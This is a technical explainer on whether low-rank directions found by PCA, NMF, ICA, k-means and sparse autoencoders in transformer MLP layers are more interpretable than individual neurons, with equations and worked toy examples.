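# Are low-rank directions in transformer MLP layers more interpretable than neurons?

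## What are neurons and directions in an MLP layer, and why compare them?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models and many image models. It splits its input into tokens (for text, words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and revises those lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a GPT-style model's parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

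An MLP layer often has thousands of neurons. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent, would like each neuron to respond to one recognisable thing, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead study a small number of weighted combinations of neurons, found with standard data-compression methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They hope these combinations have more consistent meanings than individual neurons.

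### The layer in equations

Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Every attention part and every MLP layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output back to it. Write $x$ for the residual stream as it enters an MLP layer (after a rescaling step called normalisation) and $d$ for its length. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gave the layer as two matrices with a nonlinearity between them:

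$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\max(0,\; W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ has $n$ rows and $W_{\text{out}}$ has $n$ columns, where $n$ is the number of neurons. In the original model, $d$ was 512 and $n$ was 2048. Its nonlinearity, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Later models replaced ReLU with a smoother function called GELU and, as Ge recounts in *ParGLU* (2026), kept the two matrices.

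The same equation is easier to interpret as a sum over neurons, which is how Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, sets it out. Leaving out the constants $b$ and writing $\sigma$ for the nonlinearity:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, w_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(r_i \cdot x)$$

Here $r_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. The dot product $r_i \cdot x$ is large when the residual stream points along $r_i$. The nonlinearity turns this dot product into the neuron's activation $a_i$, and the layer adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream. So each neuron "reads" from one direction of the residual stream and "writes" to another.

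The feature a neuron detects can differ from the one it writes. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin. Kearney, working with the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J, found neurons whose write direction nearly matches or nearly opposes their read direction, so that they strengthen or erase whatever they detect. A neuron's "meaning" therefore has an input side and an output side, and the text that activates the neuron is evidence only about the input side.

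Most current models use a different MLP layer, with a third matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several "gated" versions, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream together. In the most popular one, SwiGLU, the activation is

$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Swish is close to zero for very negative $t$ and close to $t$ for large positive $t$, so the first factor acts as a gate on the second. A gated neuron reads two directions, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and writes a third, $w_i$. To keep the parameter count the same despite the extra matrix, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3072 to 2048 in the experiments, or in general from $4d$ to about $8d/3$. The gated layers predicted missing text better than the ungated ones, but Shazeer offered no explanation for this.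 SwiGLU has since become standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

The gate makes it harder to say what a neuron means. In the classic layer, an activation is zero or positive, apart from the slightly negative values that GELU allows. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a gated activation can be strongly negative when the gate is open and $u_i \cdot x$ is well below zero. The layer then subtracts $w_i$ from the residual stream. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 18 of the small model Gemma-2-2B-it that has one coherent function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Which end counts as positive is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $w_i$ leaves the layer's output unchanged. A test that pools both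 ends would rate this neuron as inconsistent, and a test that looks only at the highest activations would miss its negative function.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and only a few of them run on any one token. In Ge's models, each token goes through one shared expert and three of the twenty others. A neuron has no activation for a token if its expert did not run, so it makes most sense to analyse each expert as a separate layer.

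### From neurons to directions

The activation vector $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists the activations of all $n$ neurons in a layer at one token position. A direction is a list of $n$ weights, $v$, and an input's score on it is the dot product $v \cdot a$.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and input A gives the activation vector (2, 0, 1) while input B gives (2, 3, 0). Neuron 1 is the direction (1, 0, 0), because the dot product of those weights with any activation vector is neuron 1's activation. Both inputs score 2 on it. On the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0), input A scores 1.2 and input B scores 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, so this direction separates two inputs that neuron 1 does not. A layer's $n$ neurons are $n$ particular directions out of infinitely many, so comparing neurons with directions means comparing one list of directions with another.

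A low-rank list is a short one. It consists of $k$ directions, with $k$ much smaller than $n$, chosen so that some mixture of them comes close to each activation vector the layer produces:

$$a \approx c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_k v_k$$

The amounts $c_j$ vary with the input, while the directions $v_j$ stay fixed. PCA, NMF and similar methods put different constraints on the $v_j$ and $c_j$.

Mixed directions differ from neurons in two ways. A classic neuron's activation depends on one direction of the residual stream, but the score on a mixed direction is $\sum_i v_i\,\sigma(r_i \cdot x)$, which in general depends on every neuron in the mix and corresponds to no single direction of the residual stream. A mixed direction can also have no effect on the layer's output. With 2048 neurons feeding a residual stream of 512 dimensions, $W_{\text{out}}$ must send a space of at least 1536 dimensions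 to zero, and activations can vary along any direction in that space without changing the output. A method that chooses directions from the activations alone ignores $W_{\text{out}}$, so in principle it can return a direction that varies a great deal from input to input but affects nothing downstream.

It matters where researchers measured a result, because directions in the activation vector, the MLP output and the residual stream are different objects. The activation vector has $n$ entries and comes before $W_{\text{out}}$. The MLP output has $d$ entries and comes after it. The residual stream also has $d$ entries, but it mixes the MLP output with everything that earlier layers added. Much of the early evidence about neurons and directions comes from yet another kind of object, the channels of convolutional networks, an older type of image model that applies the same small filters all over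 a picture.

### Why neurons might be special

Neurons are only $n$ directions among infinitely many. The usual reason given for starting with them is the nonlinearity.

Nothing makes the seventeenth coordinate of a word embedding (the vector a model assigns to a word at the start) more meaningful than any other direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine multiplying every word embedding by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so the model computes the same outputs even though the coordinates of its embeddings are completely different.

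Now try the same trick inside an MLP layer. Let two neurons have the values 1 and −1 just before the nonlinearity. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If one first rotates the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The second neuron should be at zero and it is at −1. The rotation no longer cancels, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the rotation has mixed them. Researchers call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. (An analyst can still rotate the activation vectors on paper, once the network has produced them, and PCA does roughly that. The network itself does not change.)

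Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares neurons to bytes in computer memory. Processors operate on bytes, so programs tend to keep one thing in each byte instead of scattering its bits around. Similarly, a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately encourages training to align meanings with neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether neurons are interpretable, not a guarantee that they are. In theory, the residual stream's axes should be arbitrary, but in practice some stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

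Kearney tested the idea on GPT-2 medium, using vectors from the residual stream and from the outputs that layers add to it, not MLP activations. For each of a dozen linguistic concepts, Kearney took 5,000 tokens that had it and 5,000 that did not, and searched six sets of directions for the one whose score best separated the two groups. The neurons' read directions usually won. For whether a token repeats an earlier one, measured after the attention part of layer 5, the best read direction was right 94% of the time and the best singular vector of the residual stream (a close relative of a PCA direction) 62%, where guessing gives 50%. For "third to last token in the sentence", measured at the same spot, the results were closer, at 64% and 61%. However, GPT-2 has four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions, so the neurons had four times as many chances to include the best direction.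 The neurons' write directions, which are equally numerous but have no neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity straight after them, came second, which is roughly what one would expect if having more candidates explained part of the read directions' success.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) offers a more recent argument for neurons, based on how they learn. It trained MLPs on synthetic data made of Gaussian clusters, where a different direction predicts the answer in each cluster. The networks learned the clusters and the cluster-specific rules together, and their neurons specialised in the process. The more clusters there were, the fewer examples the networks needed relative to methods that fit one low-rank structure to all the data at once. It is far from clear that natural text has a similar structure, but if it does, a short global list of directions may be a poor description of what the neurons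 have learned.

### Why a neuron might still not carry one meaning

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated inputs. Gurnee and colleagues show such neurons in the early layers of Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, where a single neuron activates on many short word sequences with no obvious connection. The best-known example is an older one, a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, though researchers now dispute how to interpret that neuron.

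The superposition hypothesis is one explanation of polysemantic neurons. According to this hypothesis, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them as directions that overlap slightly. A feature here is roughly a property of the input worth tracking. In $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$.

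Elhage, Hume and colleagues built a tiny network that does this. It is trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU. When all the features are usually active, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five in a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is active at strength 1 produces a false score of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ on each of its two neighbours and a negative score on the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and then applying the ReLU removes all four false scores and leaves the true feature at 0.69. But if two features on either side of a third are active at once, the third gets a false score of 0.62, and half of that remains after the subtraction. Superposition is therefore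 useful only when such features are rarely active together.

In a real MLP layer, the equivalent of a pentagon direction would be a weighted combination of neurons, each of which also takes part in many other combinations. Gurnee and colleagues give an example from the early layers of Pythia, where several polysemantic neurons respond to the compound "social security". Each of these neurons also responds to many other phrases, so it takes the combination to identify the compound.

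If a layer represents more features than its $n$ neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, then a low-rank method cannot give every feature its own direction, because it returns far fewer than $n$ directions. The hypothesis alone does not determine how interpretable those directions are. They might still be interpretable on average if they follow the features that are active most of the time and leave out the many rare ones, as the toy network's behaviour with dense features suggests. Or each direction might blend many features and be less interpretable than a neuron.

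The hypothesis itself is not secure either. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models. But in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its standard evidence for polysemanticity and superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this argument and the mixed reactions to it in *I Can See Everything* (2026).

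### One question and its neighbours

The question is whether the inputs that score highest on a typical low-rank direction share a single meaning more often than those that score highest on a typical neuron. To test this, one can run a large sample of text or images through a trained transformer, record the activation vectors from one MLP layer, and compute $k$ low-rank directions from them. One can then collect the highest-scoring inputs for each direction and each neuron and compare how often they share a single meaning.

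This claim is easily confused with a much weaker one, that some directions in the layer are meaningful. Hardly anyone doubts the weaker claim. One example is enough to prove it, and since every neuron is a direction, that example can be a single interpretable neuron. A few striking PCA directions in a paper's opening figure prove only the weaker claim.

To show that low-rank directions are more meaningful on average than neurons, researchers have to choose both by a rule fixed in advance, score them on the same inputs with the same measure of consistency, and report the average scores and how many of each they scored. Comparing the top ten PCA directions with ten thousand unselected neurons doesn't test this claim, because it compares the layer's ten most prominent patterns with everything the layer does.

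The claim that low-rank directions are the units the model computes with is causal, and showing that the directions are readable does not establish it. Kearney points out that an analyst may be able to recover a word's part of speech from a late layer even though the model no longer uses it. Real units of computation can also be unreadable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggest that a protein-folding model such as AlphaFold might rely on chemical structures that no human has a concept for, which would fail every test of readability.

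Evidence about units of computation comes from intervening on the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is") when every other unit is fixed at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons in the MLP activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP output, which fits the idea of a privileged basis. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. That made neurons comparable to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are trained models that rewrite a vector as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues did not test PCA or NMF directions, so we don't know how many of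 those the task would need.

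## How do PCA, NMF and related methods choose their directions?

All of these methods start from the same table of numbers. A researcher runs $m$ inputs through the model, records one layer's activation vector for each, and sets the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, so that each row belongs to one neuron. Written for every input at once, the approximation $a \approx c_1 v_1 + \dots + c_k v_k$ becomes

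$$X \approx VC$$

The $k$ columns of $V$ are the directions, and each column of $C$ holds the amount of each direction in one input. The product $VC$ is a compact rank-$k$ approximation of $X$. With 10,000 neurons, a million tokens and $k = 100$, $X$ has ten billion entries, while $V$ and $C$ together have about a hundred million.

Most of the methods look for the $V$ and $C$ with the smallest squared error:

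$$\lVert X - VC \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,t} \big(X_{it} - (VC)_{it}\big)^2$$

The error alone cannot settle which directions to use. Replace $v_1$ and $v_2$ by their sum and their difference. Since

$$c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 = \tfrac{c_1 + c_2}{2}(v_1 + v_2) + \tfrac{c_1 - c_2}{2}(v_1 - v_2),$$

the new pair gives exactly the same approximation with different directions, which may have quite different meanings. Something else has to pick the directions, and in each method that something is a constraint. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, wrote k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as one minimisation problem with different constraints. The table adds SNMF and independent component analysis (ICA), which fits the template only loosely because it does not choose its directions by their error.

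| Method | Constraint on the directions $V$ | Constraint on the amounts $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, SVD | perpendicular, unit length | none |
| ICA | none | uncorrelated, equal variance, as far from a bell curve as possible |
| k-means | none | a single 1 for each input, zeros elsewhere |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| SNMF | none | no negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | none, and usually more directions than the vector has entries | few non-zero entries, none negative |

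To compare the methods, suppose a layer has three neurons. Concept A activates them as (1, 1, 0) and concept B as (0, 1, 1). Half of the inputs contain only A, and the other half contain only B. Neuron 2 is polysemantic, while neurons 1 and 3 each respond to one concept. A method that gave each concept its own direction would return (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

### Perpendicular directions

The first direction in a singular value decomposition (SVD) is the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_t (v \cdot a_t)^2$, the sum of squared scores over all inputs. Each later direction maximises the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. PCA subtracts each neuron's average activation first, so it maximises the variance of the scores. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other $k$ directions give a smaller reconstruction error than the first $k$.

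In the example, the average activation vector is (0.5, 1, 0.5). An A input differs from it by (0.5, 0, −0.5) and a B input by (−0.5, 0, 0.5). All the variation lies on one line, so PCA finds a single direction, $(1, 0, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. A scores 0.71 on it and B scores −0.71. This direction separates the two concepts, but neither has its own direction. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring inputs would label it "A". Flipping the direction's signs gives an equally good PCA solution, which the same person would label "B".

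The direction also puts no weight on neuron 2, which has no variance because it is 1 for every input. Fel and colleagues describe the same problem in image models. If every picture in a set of dog photographs shows a dog's head, PCA can miss the head because its presence doesn't vary.

Without the subtraction, the first direction is $(1, 2, 1)/\sqrt{6}$, which accounts for 75% of the total sum of squares. Its largest weight is on the polysemantic neuron. A and B both score 1.22 on it, so its top-activating inputs would be an arbitrary mixture of the two. The second direction separates A from B and accounts for the remaining 25%.

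Centring avoids this blend only because every input contains one of the two concepts. Suppose instead that 10% of inputs contain A, 10% contain B and the remaining 80% leave all three neurons at zero, which is closer to how rarely most concepts appear in text. The variance is then 0.24 along $(1, 2, 1)/\sqrt{6}$ and 0.10 along $(1, 0, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Centred PCA therefore also puts the blend first, because the largest source of variation is now whether an input contains either concept.

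The patterns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are 60 degrees apart, so a method that returns only perpendicular directions cannot return both, no matter how much data it is given.

PCA can also fail when the features are perpendicular. Suppose two unrelated features each have a neuron to themselves, and each is present at strength 1 in 10% of inputs. The neurons are then uncorrelated and both have a variance of 0.09, so any two perpendicular directions in their plane account for the variance equally well. PCA may return the two clean neurons, or it may return $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mix the features completely. The choice depends on rounding errors or on which inputs were sampled. Similarly, Gillis and Kumar (2014) note in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that even the space spanned by the best $r$ directions is unique only if the $r$th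 and $(r+1)$th singular values, which measure how much each direction accounts for, are different.

Exact ties are unlikely in real activations, but near-ties have much the same effect, because a slightly different sample can change the directions a lot. This may explain why Fel and colleagues found PCA by far the least stable of the methods they compared. They factorised activations from the penultimate layer of three convolutional image networks, separately for ten classes of image. When they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, their measure of how much the directions changed was about 0.4 for PCA, 0.15 for NMF and below 0.1 for k-means. PCA had the lowest reconstruction error on all three networks, but it beat NMF by only 0.02 or 0.03, with errors ranging from 0.54 to 0.84. They computed the directions within one class at a time, so the difference in stability may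 not carry over to a transformer's MLP activations on general text.

### Unusual directions instead of large ones

ICA starts by removing the information that PCA relies on. After centring the data, it "whitens" them, which means stretching and shrinking the space until every direction has the same variance and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. The only freedom left is a rotation. ICA picks the rotation whose scores look least like a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. A common measure of this, for a score $s$ with mean 0 and variance 1, is

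$$J(s) = \big(\mathbb{E}[\log\cosh s] - \mathbb{E}[\log\cosh g]\big)^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average and $g$ is a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance.

Such directions are likely to be meaningful because a score built from many unrelated influences tends towards a bell curve, while a score that is near zero for most inputs and large for a few does not. Excess kurtosis is a simpler measure of departure from a bell curve. In the example with two clean neurons, it is 5.1 for each neuron and 2.6 for the 45-degree mixtures. ICA can therefore find the two neurons, whereas PCA could find them only by chance.

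Liu and Han (2026) make this argument for language models in *ICA Lens*, using the residual stream and token embeddings of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base rather than MLP activations. They found that directions from publicly released sparse autoencoders were much less Gaussian than random directions, although the autoencoders weren't trained for this. They take this as a sign that non-Gaussianity and interpretability go together. They also found that the least Gaussian directions tended to need the least surrounding text to activate. ICA may therefore partly favor simple directions, such as those that respond to one particular word, which are easy to label whether or not they affect the model much.

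ICA is guaranteed to find the true features only if they are statistically independent. Concepts A and B are dependent, because an input that contains one never contains the other. If both are rare, the dependence is slight and ICA separates them almost cleanly. In the original version, where every input has one or the other, the centred data lie on a line, so ICA can only return the same direction as PCA.

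### Clusters and additive parts

K-means sorts the inputs into $k$ groups and represents each input by its group's average. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) shows that k-means is also a factorisation, with the averages in $V$ and a single 1 in each column of $C$. On the three-neuron example, k-means with two clusters returns exactly (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

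K-means works less well when concepts combine. If some inputs contain both A and B, with activations (1, 2, 1), k-means with two clusters has to group them with the As or with the Bs. If the three kinds of input are equally common and the mixed ones go with the As, that cluster's average becomes (1, 1.5, 0.5). With three clusters, the combination of A and B gets its own cluster, as if it were a third concept. Most words in a text have many properties at once (a part of speech, a topic, a position in the sentence), so assigning each input to only one cluster is a severe restriction.

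NMF represents each input as a sum of directions, with no negative values in either the directions or their amounts. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, contrast this with PCA, which can use a large positive amount of one direction and partly cancel it with a negative amount of another. Because nothing can cancel in NMF, each direction has to be actually present in the inputs that use it. On photographs of faces, for instance, PCA yields ghostly whole faces, while NMF yields local parts such as mouths and noses.

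With two parts, NMF recovers A and B in the example, and it is easy to see why. Two parts that reproduce the data exactly must lie in the same plane as the data, where every vector has the form

$$s\,(1, 1, 0) + t\,(0, 1, 1) = (s,\; s + t,\; t)$$

Neurons 1 and 3 can't have negative values, so neither $s$ nor $t$ can be negative. Each part is therefore a mixture of A and B. Since amounts can only add, two such mixtures can reproduce both a pure A and a pure B only if one of them is A and the other is B. These two parts also reproduce the inputs that contain both, because (1, 2, 1) is A plus B.

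The argument depends on the two zeros. Suppose that A also activates neuron 3 slightly, as (1, 1, 0.2), and B activates neuron 1 slightly, as (0.2, 1, 1). NMF can still return these two patterns, but (0.96, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.96) also reproduce every input with no error, and so do many pairs in between. With this second pair, an A input is mostly the first part with a little of the second. The pair that NMF returns depends on where the algorithm starts. Lee and Seung's standard procedure repeatedly multiplies each entry of $V$ and $C$ by a correction factor. The error never rises, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

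This matters because, according to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), NMF owes its interpretability to uniqueness: under suitable conditions it can identify the factors that generated the data, which SVD cannot do. The best-known condition is separability. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) explains that it comes from the analysis of satellite images, where it requires each material to have at least one pixel that contains only that material. The equivalent for a neural network is an input that contains only one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes separability as enough to make the result unique, but the leaky version of the example is separable and still has many solutions. Separability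 helps an algorithm that searches for pure inputs or prefers the narrowest set of parts that covers the data, but not one that only minimises the error.

Plain NMF has a more basic problem with current transformers, whose activations can be negative. It approximates activations as sums of non-negative parts in non-negative amounts, and these sums can't be negative. ReLU activations are never negative. GELU activations fall only to about −0.17, so setting the negative ones to zero loses little. SwiGLU activations can be large and negative, so setting those to zero would delete whatever a neuron does at its negative end. Adding a constant to every activation would make them all non-negative but would also introduce a large part that is present in every input. Another option is to give each neuron two rows, one for its positive values and one for the magnitudes of its negative values. This keeps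 all the information but doubles the number of rows, and a neuron's two rows can end up in different parts.

Like NMF, SNMF requires the amounts to be nonnegative, but it allows directions to have negative entries. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) chose it for MLP activations for this reason in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) had used it for the same reason in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, on the residual stream of a language model that captions images.

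NMF needed its constraint on the directions to recover A and B. Without that constraint, SNMF can return the same two patterns, but it can equally return (1, 0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, 1), which also reproduce both concepts exactly. The remaining constraint, on the amounts, is weak. Gillis and Kumar show that SNMF with $r$ directions always has a solution at least as accurate as the best unconstrained approximation with $r - 1$. This is because a large enough triangle can enclose any set of points in a plane, so positive amounts of its three corners can reproduce what two directions produce with amounts of either sign. On non-negative data such as ReLU activations, SNMF can usually match the SVD's error without an extra direction.

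For example, Ding and colleagues factorised a matrix of five rows and seven columns with two directions. The error was 0.27940 for SVD and 0.27944 for SNMF, yet the two sets of directions looked quite different. They regard this as good news because SNMF, the more interpretable method, is almost as accurate. But accuracy then gives almost no reason to choose one set over the other. If SNMF directions are meaningful, this is probably due in large part to other parts of the method, such as starting from k-means clusters, as Ding and colleagues do, or setting most of each direction's weights to zero, as Shafran and colleagues do.

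When a method's directions are not perpendicular, inputs can be ranked for a direction either by their dot product with it or by the amount of it in the method's description of each input. A B input, (0, 1, 1), has a dot product of 1 with the direction (1, 1, 0) because neuron 2 takes part in both concepts, but the amount of that direction in NMF's description of the input is 0. At double strength, (0, 2, 2), the B input has a dot product of 2, the same as an ordinary A input, and its amount is still 0. To pick out A alone, the dot product needs different weights, such as $(2, 1, -1)/3$, on which A scores 1 and B scores 0. Liu and Han give each ICA component one set of weights for detecting it and another for the pattern it adds to the activations. Ranking inputs by the dot product can therefore make an NMF direction look polysemantic when ranking them by amount would not.

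### More features than directions

Neuron 2 in the example is polysemantic because the neurons are not aligned with the concepts, even though the layer has three neurons and only two concepts to represent. Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen in trained networks, so polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. When polysemanticity has this cause, a few well-chosen directions are enough to separate the concepts completely.

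Under superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so a small set of directions cannot include a separate one for each feature. If a layer with 10,000 neurons represents 50,000 features, 100 directions can represent at most 0.2% of them individually. The remaining features either fall outside the approximation or share directions with others.

Adding a third concept, C, with activations (1, 0, 1) shows what sharing looks like. The three concepts are equally common, and each input contains one of them. Every neuron now responds to two concepts. The first SVD direction is $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$, on which all three concepts score 1.15, and it accounts for two thirds of the sum of squares. The other two directions tie at one sixth each, so the choice between them is arbitrary. NMF with two parts can give A its own part and cover B and C with the blend (1, 1, 2), which results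 in exactly the same error as the SVD. By symmetry, B or C could equally well have had its own part. The blended part responds most to B and C, so it is no more consistent than a neuron.

With three parts, the concepts (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) again reproduce every input. But $k$ now equals the number of neurons, so the neurons are a perfect solution too. Using each neuron as a part and its activation as the amount gives zero error for any non-negative activations. Since both solutions fit perfectly, we can no longer use the error to choose between the concepts and the neurons.

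Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) get round the limit by having more directions than the vector they describe has entries. Barez and colleagues give four to eight times as many as the standard choice for the residual stream in a model's middle layers. Researchers usually train SAEs on the residual stream or the MLP output, though the method works on MLP activations too. For an activation vector $a$, the usual objective is

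$$\lVert a - Vz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ea + b)$$

The columns of $V$, kept at unit length, form the dictionary. The small network with weights $E$ and $b$ computes the amounts $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using them. PCA and NMF have no such network, but an analyst can compute the amounts for a new input directly.

With so many directions, countless mixtures reproduce the same input, and the penalty determines which one is used. Suppose we add a fourth concept, D, to the three neurons, with activations (1, 1, 1). Giving each concept its own direction now takes a dictionary of four entries. A D input can then be described exactly as either one unit of D or half a unit each of A, B and C. With entries scaled to unit length, the penalty is $1.73\lambda$ for the first description and $2.12\lambda$ for the second, so minimising it selects the one that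 uses a single concept. This works only if few features are present in each input, which is also when superposition is useful to the network.

SAEs can also have many equally good solutions. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) stress in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that small changes in an SAE's size, sparsity or training can produce a very different dictionary with a similar error. SAEs also take a lot of computation to train. Liu and Han report that Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

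In theory, then, superposition is a serious problem for using low-rank methods to list everything a layer represents. In practice, its severity depends on the inputs, because the directions only have to cover the features present in the sample, and a narrow sample contains fewer of them. Parekh and colleagues analysed one word at a time, such as "dog", with 20 directions for each. Fel and colleagues analysed one class of image at a time, and they note that the combined directions for all the classes outnumber the layer's neurons. The case against low-rank directions is strongest when a single short list of them is computed from a broad sample of text.

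### How many directions, and what explained variance measures

The number of directions, $k$, is usually a practical choice. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014), a tutorial, calls this choice "usually rather tricky", and neural network researchers have no agreed rule for it. Shafran and colleagues tried 100, 200, 300 and 400 directions per MLP layer. Liu and Han start with a large number and halve it until the ICA algorithm converges, so convergence partly determines their $k$. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues ran k-means with 128, 256 and 512 clusters on a 256-channel layer of a convolutional network, and their interpretability score hardly changed. The same may not hold for MLP layers in language models.

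The choice of $k$ matters less for PCA than for NMF or k-means. The first ten PCA directions are the same whether one computes ten or a hundred, so a larger $k$ only extends the list. NMF recomputes all its parts for each $k$. In the example with three concepts, going from two parts to three replaces the blend (1, 1, 2) with B and C. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) warns that even when $k$ equals the number of true classes in a dataset, the parts may have nothing to do with those classes. A researcher could also try several values of $k$ and report only the one with the most readable directions, so a fair comparison with neurons requires fixing $k$ beforehand or reporting every value tried.

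For PCA, the usual guide is explained variance. With $X$ centred, this is the share of the total variation that the approximation reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\lVert X - VC \rVert^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2}$$

Analysts often keep enough directions to explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. If 50 directions explain only 60%, anyone who studies just those directions misses 40% of what the layer does, measured by size.

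The percentage of variance explained gives very little information about what the directions mean. In the original two-concept example, PCA's single direction explains 100% of the variance, but neither concept has its own direction. The percentage also describes the set of directions as a whole, because rotating the $k$ directions within the space they span doesn't change it. Rotation could therefore turn 50 readable directions into 50 unreadable ones that explain the same percentage.

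A direction's share of the variance reflects how often and how strongly the layer uses it. Suppose one feature is present in half of all inputs and another in one input out of 10,000, both at strength 1. The variance of the common feature is about 2,500 times as large. PCA may therefore rank a rare feature with a clear meaning, such as the name of a particular disease, far below a common but uninteresting one, such as whether the token begins with a space.

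Large activations can distort PCA even more than frequent ones, because variance depends on the square of the activation. A feature active in one input out of 10,000 at strength 100 has about four times the variance of one active in half of them at strength 1. Liu and Han found such outliers in the residual stream, where a few token positions have enormous values, and rescaled every vector to the same length before fitting ICA. Without a similar step, the first few PCA directions may mostly describe a handful of extreme tokens.

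## How are sampled inputs used to judge whether a direction has one meaning?

PCA and NMF return each direction as a list of thousands of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone what the direction responds to. Researchers find out by scoring a large sample of inputs on the direction and checking whether the highest-scoring inputs have something in common.

Researchers usually look at only a few top inputs. Klindt and colleagues judged a direction by its top 5 images, and Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, showed people the top 16. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a collection of web text and kept the 20 with the highest activation. The sample has to contain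 enough examples of what the direction responds to. If a concept appears in one fragment out of 10,000, a sample of 50,000 contains about five examples, so about 15 of the top 20 must show something else. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any direction whose activation varied within fewer than 20 of the sampled fragments.

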